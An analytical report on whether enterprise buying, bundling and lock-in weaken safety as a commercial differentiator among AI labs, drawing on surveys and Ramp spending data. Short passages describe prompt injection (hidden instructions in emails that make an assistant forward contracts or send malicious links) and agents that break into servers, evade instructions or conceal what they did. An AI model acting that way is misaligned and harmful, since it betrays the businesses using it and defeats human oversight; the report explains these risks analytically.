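# Does competition over workflow integration weaken safety as a difference between AI labs?

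## Workplace AI assistants and the kinds of safety they can offer

A workplace AI assistant uses a large language model to help employees search company files, draft documents, write code and carry out tasks in other software. The most capable models come from a handful of companies, known as AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Labs differ in how much effort they put into safety. They have safety differentiation when buyers can notice these differences and choose between labs partly because of them. That differentiation may not survive if customers mostly want an assistant that fits their existing software at a price they can justify.

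A company of 1,000 people that already uses Microsoft 365 for email, documents and spreadsheets can add Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, for $30 per user per month, or $360,000 a year at list price. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* also lists a lighter version, Copilot Chat, at no extra cost with eligible subscriptions. Selling an assistant together with software the customer already buys is called bundling. Microsoft has taken it further with its E7 suite, which includes Copilot. Directions on Microsoft (2026) put the price of E7 at $99 per user per month, compared with $60 for the E5 suite without Copilot.

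The company can instead buy an assistant separately. With 1,000 staff, it would need an enterprise plan, since Anthropic limits its Team plan to 150 seats and OpenAI sells ChatGPT Business to teams of up to 200. For Anthropic's assistant, Claude, Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter* gives a list price of $20 per seat per month, or $240,000 a year for the company. This looks cheaper than Copilot, but according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee buys access only, and the company also pays for every token (a fragment of text, the unit in which labs meter use). Morph, a software vendor, cites Anthropic's documentation for an average of $13 per developer per active day on Claude Code, the programming tool. If 100 of the staff write code on 200 days a year, that adds $260,000, not counting other employees' use. Large customers negotiate prices,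 so these sums are rough.

Both offers include data protection and administrative controls, but neither price list covers how the model responds when a stranger asks for help with a pathogen.

### Who supplies what, and how the buyer pays

Microsoft's Copilot competes with Anthropic's Claude but may itself run on Claude. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* describes work by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, who divide the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Three are enough to describe an office assistant: the model that produces the answers, the cloud data centres that run it, and the application that staff open. When Copilot passes a request to Claude, Microsoft supplies the application and Anthropic the model. The data travels from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers at Amazon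 or Google, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) explained. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that Anthropic's models would be on by default for editing Word documents, except in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, where administrators would have to switch them on. So a company can end up using a lab's model without having chosen the lab. Some applications also use a router, software that sends each request to one of several models, often based on price.

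Buyers pay for assistants in three main ways, and vendors mix them. The buyer can pay a flat fee for each employee, as with Copilot or ChatGPT Business. It can pay per token, as with Claude's enterprise plan, which charges for tokens on top of a seat fee, or the token-based contracts described in OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. Or it can get the assistant as part of other software. Google used to charge extra for Gemini in its Workspace office suite, so one common plan cost $32 per user per month with Gemini and $12 without. Then, as ITPro's *Google Workspace is getting a Gemini makeover* reported, Google included Gemini in the plan and raised the base price by $2.

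How customers pay affects who has a reason to care which model is used. Under a flat seat fee, the vendor pays for computing, so it gains by using the cheapest model that keeps users content. Under token billing, the customer sees each model's price and looks for savings itself. When the assistant is a built-in feature, the model has no separate price. A safety premium (the extra price or extra sales a lab earns because its model is safer) would then have to reach the lab through the software vendor, if at all.

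### What integration consists of

Workflow integration means connecting an assistant to the software, data, permissions and routines a company already uses. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026) describes, for example, a salesperson preparing for a client meeting by having Claude search correspondence, the calendar and recent information about the prospect.

The assistant needs connectors, which let it read from programs such as Gmail, Slack or Microsoft 365. It also needs permissions, so that the salesperson's query turns up the client's emails but not the payroll. Over time the sales team will also save prompts that work, with the house style and the usual questions written in. At Zapier, which makes automation software, the product director Anna Marie Clifton says that Claude's "Skills" (reusable sets of instructions) "have spread like lightning". The company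 may also let the assistant act as an agent that updates the customer database, books the meeting and sends the follow-up email, with a person checking some or none of this.

All of this takes work to set up, and some of it has to be redone for a new supplier. A customer's switching cost is what it must spend or lose to replace one supplier with another. When that cost exceeds the gain from a better or cheaper rival, the customer is locked in. A company can limit its exposure to lock-in by multihoming, or using several suppliers of the same kind of product at once. For example, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reported that the design-software company Figma chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working prototypes and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features.

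### Safety for the buyer and safety for others

Kahn writes that many enterprise customers find Claude harder to push past its guardrails, and he gives three examples of what the guardrails prevent: instructions for a bioweapon, the release of company secrets, and hate speech. A customer is harmed directly if the assistant releases its secrets, but if the assistant helps a stranger build a weapon, the customer is harmed roughly as much as everyone else.

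Safety for the buyer covers data security, legal compliance and reliable behaviour, the properties whose failure harms the customer. Part of it comes from the application and the cloud. Anthropic's enterprise plan offers activity logs, control over how long data is kept, customer-held encryption keys, and a configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. OpenAI promises not to train on business data by default, and Microsoft includes enterprise data protection even in Copilot Chat. A lab with a badly behaved model could offer all of these. The rest depends on the model itself, including whether it invents figures or ignores instructions. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the test to Kahn as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

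Safety for others covers the properties whose failure harms people outside the contract, from misuse to catastrophic accidents. Harm to people who are not party to a sale is called an externality. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat it as a market failure, because companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In their example, a fake intimate image harms its victim, but that harm is not included in the cost of developing the product.

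Some familiar dangers are easier to place on this divide than others.

A data leak mostly harms the company that bought the assistant. It also harms the people named in the files, but privacy law and angry customers make the company bear part of that harm too.

Prompt injection can harm both the company that buys the assistant and people outside it. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if the user had typed them. The instructions might make the assistant forward the contracts folder to an outsider, which harms the buyer, or send malicious links to the company's suppliers from a trusted account, which harms the suppliers as well.

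An AI agent's harmful actions can hurt the company using it or people outside that company, depending on whose systems the agent can reach. Deleting the company's database hurts the company, while sending abusive messages to strangers or breaking into someone else's server to complete a task mainly hurts other people. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

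Preventing models from helping with weapons is almost purely a matter of safety for others. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. An insurer's claims department benefits no more from those safeguards than the general public does. A drug company could be worse off if a filter blocks a legitimate question about a virus.

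Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. At full scale, this too would harm everyone, and no customer could protect itself by choosing a careful supplier while others chose careless ones. On a small scale, however, an agent that evades its instructions or conceals what it did is a problem for the company that deployed it, probably before it affects anyone else.

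Cases that affect both customers and outsiders matter because they give buyers a selfish reason to pay for some of the protection that outsiders need. Some of the engineering also overlaps. Kahn describes filters at Anthropic that screen prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, and such a filter can in principle protect both the bank and the public. But Anthropic also removes certain papers on dangerous viruses from its training data and employs a team to investigate suspicious users, and most customers wouldn't notice if it stopped doing both.

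Liability law can also move the line between safety for the buyer and safety for others. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for AI harms is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that it is uncertain how well existing liability law fits these harms. If a court made deployers pay for harm their agents do to third parties, some of the safety that protects others would also protect the buyer from liability.

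### The claim in five links

The argument that competition over integration weakens safety runs as follows:

1. Companies give safety little weight when they choose an assistant.
2. Once they have connected it to their work, integration holds them in place.
3. Where the assistant comes inside other software, the software vendor chooses the model for them.
4. A lab with a safer model therefore earns no safety premium.
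5. Labs then cut safety to keep pace with their rivals.

These claims don't follow from one another as closely as they seem to. The premium for safety can disappear because buyers don't care about safety, or because they care but can't act on it, so evidence that buyers care is not enough to show that the premium will return. Concluding that labs will cut safety without a premium also requires assuming that they spend on safety only what they expect to earn back. The usual argument for that conclusion is race dynamics, the pressure on each lab to cut testing or delays because rivals may not wait. Bengio and colleagues give the standard example, in which a lab that holds back a model for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

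The opposing view is that safety helps labs win customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that the company had found synergies between its safety research and what enterprises want. In TIME's *Inside Anthropic* he went further, arguing that the way Anthropic competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Nick Johnston of Salesforce, an Anthropic customer that makes sales and customer-service software, told Kahn that its own clients, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought the model more secure. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that enterprise buyers take even warnings about catastrophe as a sign of diligence. If that is right, buyers treat a lab's concern for others as evidence that it will look after its customers.

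I would not put much weight on any of this yet, partly because Johnston runs partnerships for a company that works with Anthropic.

His clients were also asking for security, a kind of safety that protects the buyer. Only one of the five customers who praise Claude in Anthropic's announcement, the consultancy Deloitte, mentions responsible AI. Kahn attributes most of Claude's success to better performance on business tasks, especially coding, with help from Amazon, which built Claude into its cloud. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

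Better evidence could refute the argument at several points. Surveys in which buyers rank safety highly would be weak evidence against the claim that they give it little weight. Contracts that a lab won or lost because of its model's behaviour, when competing products were about equal in price and capability, would be much stronger evidence.

If companies with deep integrations moved their work to a new model within weeks of its release, integration would not be locking them in. That alone would not help the safer lab, because customers could switch to a cheaper model as easily as to a safer one.

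Software vendors would seem less powerful if administrators regularly overrode the default model. Their power would also do less harm than the argument supposes if they chose models based on safety, as Salesforce may have done under pressure from its clients. According to Kahn, Microsoft brought Claude into Copilot because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better, so that decision is not evidence that vendors choose based on safety.

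Showing a safety premium would require finding a safer lab that charges more, or sells more, than an equally capable rival with equally good distribution. High prices alone aren't enough. Claude cost considerably more than its rivals in late 2025, but Kahn attributed this to enterprises' willingness to pay for a slight advantage in accuracy.

Whether labs cut safety is the hardest part to test, because the most visible evidence is what they publish. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which tests and safeguards dangerous capabilities require, and several labs now have similar ones. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that this similarity does not prove a race to the top, since pressure from regulators could also have produced it. The money, staff and testing time that labs give to safety would be more informative than documents. The most telling case would be a lab that, with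 no legal requirement, kept a finished model off the market for safety reasons and visibly lost sales as a result.

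## What buyers say decides their choice

The claim that companies give safety little weight is about preferences, so we can check it by asking buyers. Pollsters, consultancies and venture capital firms have done this repeatedly since 2024. The answers are easy to misread without knowing how companies buy software, because a company may rule out some products early based on one property, then ignore that property when choosing among the rest.

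### From need to signature

The company of 1,000 people might be an insurer whose claims department wants help summarising case files. The head of claims starts with a shortlist, which will probably include whatever the insurer's main software supplier sells and anything the staff already use on their own. Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users, compared with 7% for traditional software. Public rankings of models help to shorten the list. Large companies increasingly use them as a first filter, according to *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

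Next, the insurer's security and legal teams send each supplier a questionnaire. They ask where the data goes, how long the supplier keeps it, whether it trains models on it and who pays if a customer sues. They usually also want a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of how the supplier protects the data it holds. The insurer rejects any assistant whose terms it can't accept, even if the assistant writes well. According to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), the terms on keeping data can matter more than benchmark scores.

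Claims handlers test the remaining products by running them on old files and comparing the products' summaries with their own. One executive told Wang and colleagues that "it's hard to pick without really trialing things", even with benchmarks available.

Then the finance department negotiates the price, which is difficult when part of the bill depends on how many tokens the claims handlers will use. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), which covers 306 senior executives in IT and AI departments across 38 countries, describes a deep-seated preference for predictable costs that many suppliers' pricing does not meet. Finally, someone senior approves the purchase, often after many colleagues have had a say. Verdantix concluded that too many stakeholders are involved in these decisions.

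Real purchases are less orderly. Menlo Ventures found that 47% of AI deals reach production, compared with 25% for traditional software, and suggested that quick benefits let buyers "short-circuit standard procurement processes". Governments tend to be more formal. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) divides a city's purchase into seven stages, from planning to the period after deployment. City employees were asked whether they assess an AI system's risks before writing the request for proposals, the document that invites suppliers to bid. The timing matters because it is hard to count a risk against a bidder later if the request didn't mention it.

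No one at the insurer is responsible for asking whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. The question would come up only in the security and legal review, and only if someone had added it to the questionnaire.

### Gates and scores

A gate is a requirement that a supplier either meets or fails. In a scorecard from the consultancy Claude Implementation, for instance, lacking a SOC 2 certificate can disqualify a supplier regardless of its other scores. Digital Applied's *AI Vendor Risk Assessment* (2026) sets go/no-go gates within a 50-point checklist. The checklist covers risks to the buyer in security, compliance certificates, data handling, model provenance and operational resilience.

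Once every lab on the shortlist has met a requirement, that requirement no longer affects the choice. A lab whose data protection goes far beyond the requirement has no advantage over one that barely meets it. Many air passengers treat safety the same way. They care about it a great deal, but they assume every airline in the search results is safe enough and sort by price.

Gates give labs a reason to meet the required standard, since a lab that fails loses the whole contract. If only one lab meets a new requirement, it can also win every buyer who insists on it until its rivals catch up. Passing quickly has some value too. In *AI Vendor Race*, an analysis for the research firm Gartner, Lee (2026) advises technology companies to build guardrails because they remove friction for buyers and so shorten sales cycles. Safety brings a commercial return in this case, but the return comes from getting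 through the review sooner, and a rival with adequate guardrails can get it too.

With a scored criterion, by contrast, a better answer earns more points, though the reward may still be small. Atonement Licensing (2026), another consultancy, publishes a template for requests for proposals in which governance and observability count for 10% of the total. In two of the six questions under that heading, the buyer asks for the model's system card (the lab's report on the model's tests and known limitations) and a summary of recent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

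If the six questions count equally, those two are worth 3.3 points out of 100. A lab that scores five out of five on both gains 1.3 points over a rival that scores three on both. Suppose that price carries 25 points, as in the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook*, and that the cheapest bid gets all 25 while higher bids get proportionately fewer. The lab with the better answers would lose its 1.3-point lead if it charged about 5.6% more than its rival. On the insurer's seat bill of $240,000, the better testing would be worth roughly $13,500 a year.

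Some scores also have a ceiling. In Claude Implementation's scorecard, a supplier that "fully meets" the requirement gets the top mark, so improving further doesn't raise its score.

This makes survey answers ambiguous. A manager who calls security very important may use it to choose between the finalists, or only to decide which products become finalists. Labs have a commercial reason to be safer than their competitors only if buyers compare finalists on safety.

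### Accuracy and security ahead of cost

The largest survey is Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). On 21–24 July, Morning Consult questioned 3,003 American managers who make or influence business decisions. It drew 500 from companies with 5,000 or more employees, 500 from companies with 1,000 to 4,999, and 2,003 from businesses of any size, most of which had fewer than 100 employees.

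Morning Consult asked how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. At the largest companies, 78% called accurate, high-quality outputs very important, 75% said the same of security and the protection of their data, and 73% of meeting legal and compliance rules. Overall cost ranked eighth, at 52%. At companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, it came last, at 45%, while accuracy reached 83%. Across businesses of all sizes, cost came sixth, at 54%, behind ease of use for employees, at 58%.

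The order of the top three means little, because the margin of error for each group of 500 is four percentage points. Cost ranked eighth of 12 factors, but most respondents at the largest companies still called it very important, and most must have said the same of each of the seven factors above it. Respondents did not have to choose between factors.

Morning Consult's write-up discusses five of the 12 factors: accuracy, security, legal and compliance requirements, cost, and ease of use. All five concern the buyer's own interests. If the other seven include harm to the public, it ranked below the top three at the largest companies.

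The answers about past decisions are more useful because they concern something the company did. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the previous year, 49% cited better model quality or performance as a major reason, 48% cited security, privacy or data governance, and 22% cited lower cost. At companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, the figures were 65%, 65% and 28%. Most of these changes were additions. Among the largest companies, 44% had added at least one platform and 5% had reduced the number they used. 27% relied on a single main platform company-wide, and 36% said they might replace a main platform within a year.

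Anthropic, the lab best known for safety, is not the most widely used, even though buyers say they put security first. Microsoft Copilot was approved or in use at 73% of the largest companies, Google's Gemini at 47%, ChatGPT Enterprise at 44% and Claude at 20%. These figures understate Anthropic's reach, because some Copilot customers use Claude without having chosen it.

Buyers' concern for their own data can also reduce safety for others. Among respondents at the largest companies, 45% said they were likely to shift more of their use to open-source or self-hosted models. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that large companies often preferred to run such models on their own premises for data security and compliance. That keeps the data in-house, but the lab that trained the model can no longer watch for misuse.

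### Trust, integration and the familiar supplier

Buyers also say they prefer companies they know. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports an a16z survey of 100 executives at large companies, found that 65% preferred established suppliers' products when these were available. They cited trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement.

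An expert-network company picked the respondents from its own database, not at random, and all of them were already deploying AI. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may over-represent companies that are further ahead with AI. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine points around that 65%. Wang's firm also discloses that it has invested in OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about its comparisons between labs, though less so about a finding that mainly benefits Microsoft.

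Larger surveys had similar results. Futurum Group (2026) polled 830 IT decision-makers worldwide and found that 65.9% bought mostly from integrated platforms, up from 60% in the second half of 2025. Only 20.7% preferred to pick the best product for each purpose. The executives Verdantix surveyed said integration capabilities and security credentials were their main priorities when choosing AI agents.

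"Trust" in these answers probably has little to do with how a model behaves. A company that has stored its email with Microsoft for ten years trusts Microsoft with its data, and it can extend that trust to Copilot without knowing which lab's model it uses. Procurement is simpler partly because the supplier passed the security and legal review years ago, while a newcomer still has to go through it even if its model is safer.

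### How the reasons for switching have moved

The best evidence that safety wins customers used to come from a 2024 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The report, as quoted on Willison's blog (2024), listed "security and safety considerations" as the most common reason for moving to a new model, at 46%, followed by price at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. These gaps are so small that the ranking would have been unreliable even if every respondent had understood "safety" the same way.

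By mid-2025, the order had changed. *Changing of the guard*, an article on the German technology news site heise, reported that in Menlo's new survey 61% cited performance as a reason to switch, 36% price and 22% security and compliance. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, so few respondents may have been speaking from recent experience.

| Survey | Performance or quality | Security | Price or cost |
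|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2024, quoted by Willison | 42% | 46% (with safety) | 44% |
| Menlo, mid-2025, reported by heise | 61% | 22% (with compliance) | 36% |
| Morning Consult, July 2026, 5,000 or more employees | 49% | 48% (with privacy and data governance) | 22% |
| Morning Consult, July 2026, 1,000 to 4,999 employees | 65% | 65% (with privacy and data governance) | 28% |

The surveys used different samples and questions, so the table doesn't show a trend. Security's score ranges from well below that of price to more than double it. In its December 2025 report, based on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers, Menlo attributed Anthropic's rise to its lead in coding. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it would have had good reason to credit safety if its data had supported that.

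Price also looks more important when the question is about running costs. In 2025, one executive told Wang and colleagues that for most tasks "all the models perform well enough now", so pricing mattered much more. For simple or internal jobs, the choice often came down to cost alone. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) reported in July that most senior leaders in its survey of at least 500 American decision-makers were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), the share of companies that named the price per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September. Morning Consult's *Enterprise AI for SMBs* lists unclear pricing among small firms' biggest obstacles to adoption, at 27%, slightly behind worries about commitment.

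Cost ranked eighth in Morning Consult's larger survey, which is consistent with these findings. That survey asked about keeping or changing a platform, and a company worried about its token bill can keep the platform and send routine work to a cheaper model. In December, EY (2026) reported from its next poll that senior leaders willingly accept higher overhead and slower rollouts to secure their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor.

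### What buyers ask suppliers to show

Questionnaires and contracts are better evidence than opinion polls in one respect, because somebody had to decide which questions were worth a supplier's time. Some of them cover model safety. The ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), which the American civil-liberties organisation sends to its own suppliers, asks for any red-teaming results and impact assessments, or an explanation of why they are unavailable. Atonement Licensing's template goes further and asks suppliers to promise that they will tell the customer about any significant change in how the model behaves, in its alignment training or in the classifiers that screen for unsafe content.

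Suppliers could include information about safety for others in their answers to these questions, but they don't have to. A supplier could answer the red-teaming question by describing only tests for leaked customer data, and none of the questions mentions a lab's safety framework. The most detailed lists focus on security. Braidwood (2026), who runs the AI vendor GLACIS, calls a Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire the de facto baseline for evaluating AI suppliers. The questionnaire accompanies 243 control objectives in 18 security domains.

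Public buyers may have more reason than private ones to consider harm to the public. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises governments to look at how suppliers reduce the risks of misinformation and misuse. For smaller purchases, however, the Partnership limits the essential checks to compliance and security documents, service levels, and transparent costs. Massachusetts's tender for a state AI assistant asked for staff training on responsible use and the technology's environmental impact. The tender raised an externality, but it asked the supplier to teach employees about the harm, not to reduce it.

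The US federal government has focused on protecting its own data. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) covers a draft clause for language models that process government data, written by the General Services Administration, which handles much of federal purchasing. According to PubKGroup's summary, the clause would give the government ownership of its data, forbid suppliers to train on it and require notice of incidents within 72 hours. An earlier draft would also have let the government use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", but Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency has since dropped that provision. It could have overridden a lab's own limits on how customers use its models, so a buyer may sometimes want weaker protections for other people than the lab offers.

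Buyers who ask the right questions may still not get usable answers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a 23-question form that more than 300 American public bodies use to learn about AI products. They scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. Twenty-one gave no performance results, including 18 that named a measure without giving a number. One supplier reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and none reported a test on a public dataset.

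Agencies therefore often fall back on SOC 2 and ISO certificates, which cover an organisation's practices. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour or bias. This helps explain why buyers make security a condition of purchase far more often than model safety. A purchasing officer can check in a minute whether a supplier has a certificate, but judging a red-team report takes expertise that many buyers don't have.

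Frontier labs publish far more than most of these suppliers did. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 153-page system card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5, and argued that the longer document "enables procurement conversations that a 60-page card cannot". That may be right, but page count is a poor measure of safety, and a buyer who can't evaluate either card may check only that both exist.

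### Whether "price over safety" fits

VentureBeat makes the strongest case that buyers already choose on safety. It quotes Gunjan Patel, an engineering director at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, as saying that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs". His example was that Anthropic's staff discuss security in every meeting. The software company GitLab found that Claude stood out for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors", though VentureBeat itself says this remark uses safety language to describe reliability. Both customers got safety that benefits the buyer, and neither statement shows that they would have paid for safeguards against a stranger's misuse.

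Menlo's 2024 category, "security and safety", has the same problem. It was cited by 46%, but the share thinking of harm to outsiders could be anything from zero to 46%. The fall to 22% a year later doesn't show how many had meant safety, because the label no longer included that word and performance rose by 19 points over the same period.

Managers also have reasons to give a respectable answer. Telling a pollster that security matters is easy, while saying that they chose the cheapest product may sound careless. EY sells advice on cybersecurity and risk, so it has an interest in finding leaders willing to pay for both. The habit isn't limited to AI, since companies also put security first when EY (2026) asked them in an earlier survey what they valued in technology suppliers.

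Asking companies what they already require would reveal more. In the survey in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), organisations rate how far they apply particular measures when buying AI, from "not applied" to required for every relevant system. Separate items cover a supplier's process for identifying risks and its documentation of a model's limitations. Managers can exaggerate here too, but inventing a procurement rule is harder than claiming a general concern.

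Measuring a safety premium would take a conjoint study, in which buyers choose repeatedly between offers that differ in price and other features. The insurer might choose between a $20 seat with a model that outside experts had tested for misuse and an $18 seat with an otherwise identical model that they hadn't tested. Enough such choices would show how much more buyers would pay for the testing. None of the surveys above reports such a comparison.

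*PRISM-X* (2026) used another method that discourages exaggeration. It asked people to state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide got access at that cost. This gave people a reason to bid what the subscription was worth to them, since a higher bid could make them overpay and a lower one could lose them a purchase they wanted. The participants were individuals recruited online, and the experiment did not isolate the value of safety. To measure that value for corporate buyers, a study would have to vary only the model's safeguards.

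In Morning Consult's survey, large companies put security and compliance well above cost, and those that had changed their AI setup cited security about twice as often as savings. Menlo's 2025 figures point the other way, so the ranking isn't settled, but on the evidence so far, "price over safety" poorly describes what large companies say about their own protection. Price probably matters more once every product on the shortlist has passed the review. The surveys don't show whether companies prefer products that are safer for other people, because a company willing to pay 5% more for that safety could have given the same answers as one willing to pay nothing extra.

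## What buyers do with their money

Payment records are harder to embellish than survey answers. The most detailed public ones for AI come from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays invoices for other businesses. Each month its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the Ramp AI Index, which gives the share of Ramp's business customers that paid for AI and the share that paid each lab. The index covered more than 50,000 American firms at the start of the year. By the autumn it covered more than 85,000, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

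### What Ramp measures and misses

A firm counts as an Anthropic customer for the month if it paid Anthropic any amount through Ramp. The index tracks which firms pay, not how much, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out, so a single seat counts as much as a contract worth millions. Since June, Ramp has also published spending per employee.

Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that card and invoice data also miss free tools and anything a company buys outside Ramp, and that a payment doesn't prove that staff use the product. Ramp acknowledged in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that its 4.5% figure for Google is probably too low, because many firms get Gemini inside their Workspace plans. Bundling also obscures adoption of Microsoft's Copilot and of the Claude model that runs inside it.

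Ramp's customers are also disproportionately startups and technology firms. The US Census Bureau's representative survey, which Benaich compares with Ramp's index, found that 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in early May, while 50.6% of businesses on Ramp were paying for it in April. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, put paid adoption in September at more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only businesses on Ramp. The index is a reasonable guide to whether startups changed suppliers after a piece of news, but a poor guide to what an insurer with 1,000 staff did.

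### Anthropic's rise in 2026

Anthropic was growing quickly before any of the events that might have rewarded or punished it for safety. Its share rose 2.1 points to 14.3% in October 2025, its second-largest gain on record, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reports that Anthropic gained another 0.8 points in November, while OpenAI slipped to 34.8%. The table continues the series from January, starting with Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) and ending with the latest figures, from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

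| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| February | 24.4% | 34.4% | Anthropic drops its pause pledge; OpenAI signs with the Pentagon |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| *New method from here* | | | |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Government forces two Anthropic models off the market |
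| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | The models return |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | EU questions both labs about escaped agents |

The jump between April and May comes mostly from a change Ramp made to its method in June to capture more enterprise spending. Ramp explained the change in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) and reported that Anthropic had risen by 2.5 points in May while OpenAI fell by 0.1. Subtracting those changes from the May figures puts April at 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI under the new method. So OpenAI was arguably still ahead in the month when news outlets reported that Anthropic had passed it.

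Ramp revises its spending figures even more. It first put July's median spending among the top 1% of firms at about $7,400 per employee per month and soon raised that to $7,976. By the time SaaStr reported the September data, the July figure was $9,873. Because later transactions can add a third to a month's figure, a change of a few percent from one month to the next means little.

Anthropic made most of its early gains without taking customers from OpenAI. In January, each lab was losing about 4% of its customers a month, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. By spring, Ramp reported that 52% of firms using either lab used both. Combined with the April shares, this implies that about 66% of Anthropic's customers were still paying OpenAI. The other third had either dropped OpenAI or never bought from it.

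### The Pentagon dispute

The events of 2026 are imperfect natural experiments. They changed one lab's standing for reasons outside researchers' control, so researchers can compare purchases before and after. In the best-known case, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on the US military's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department, which drew a public backlash. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a supplier's business with defence contractors, but a judge temporarily blocked the designation.

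Consumers reacted within days. Claude's phone app reached the top of Apple's download chart, and Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* mentions that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz said publicly that they had started using Claude. But downloading an app is free, so the chart measures attention better than willingness to pay, and it covers individuals rather than companies.

Kharazian suspected that something similar was happening among businesses. He argued that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were roughly comparable programming tools, and that Codex was cheaper. Anthropic was also so short of computing power that it rationed every plan. It still won about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two labs. Kharazian tentatively suggested that the choice of lab might become "a signal of identity as much as a choice of technology", much as some people treat the color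 of message bubbles on iPhones, blue for other iPhones and green for Android phones, as a mark of status.

If he is right, this would be the closest thing to a market reward for protecting outsiders, because limits on surveillance and weapons mainly benefit people who are not Anthropic's customers. But the timing fits poorly, because OpenAI signed its agreement in the last days of February, after almost all of Anthropic's record gain that month. The dispute was already in the news and may have helped a little, but so may Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early that month.

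March is the better test, but the estimated effect of the dispute depends on how much Anthropic would have gained without it. Anthropic gained 1.6 points in December, 2.8 in January, 4.9 in February and 6.2 in March. The March gain was about three points above the average for the previous three months, but only 1.3 points above February's. If growth would have kept accelerating at the same pace anyway, the March gain shows no effect from the dispute.

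Comparing with OpenAI removes the effect of anything that lifted both labs. OpenAI's lead shrank by 3.7 points in January, 6.4 in February, 5.4 in March and 6.7 in April. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) gives a February lead of 11 points instead of 10, which would swap the February and March figures. There is no apparent break in March. Companies didn't leave OpenAI in a wave that month either, since its share rose by 0.8 points, or fell by 0.2 if February's lead was 11 points.

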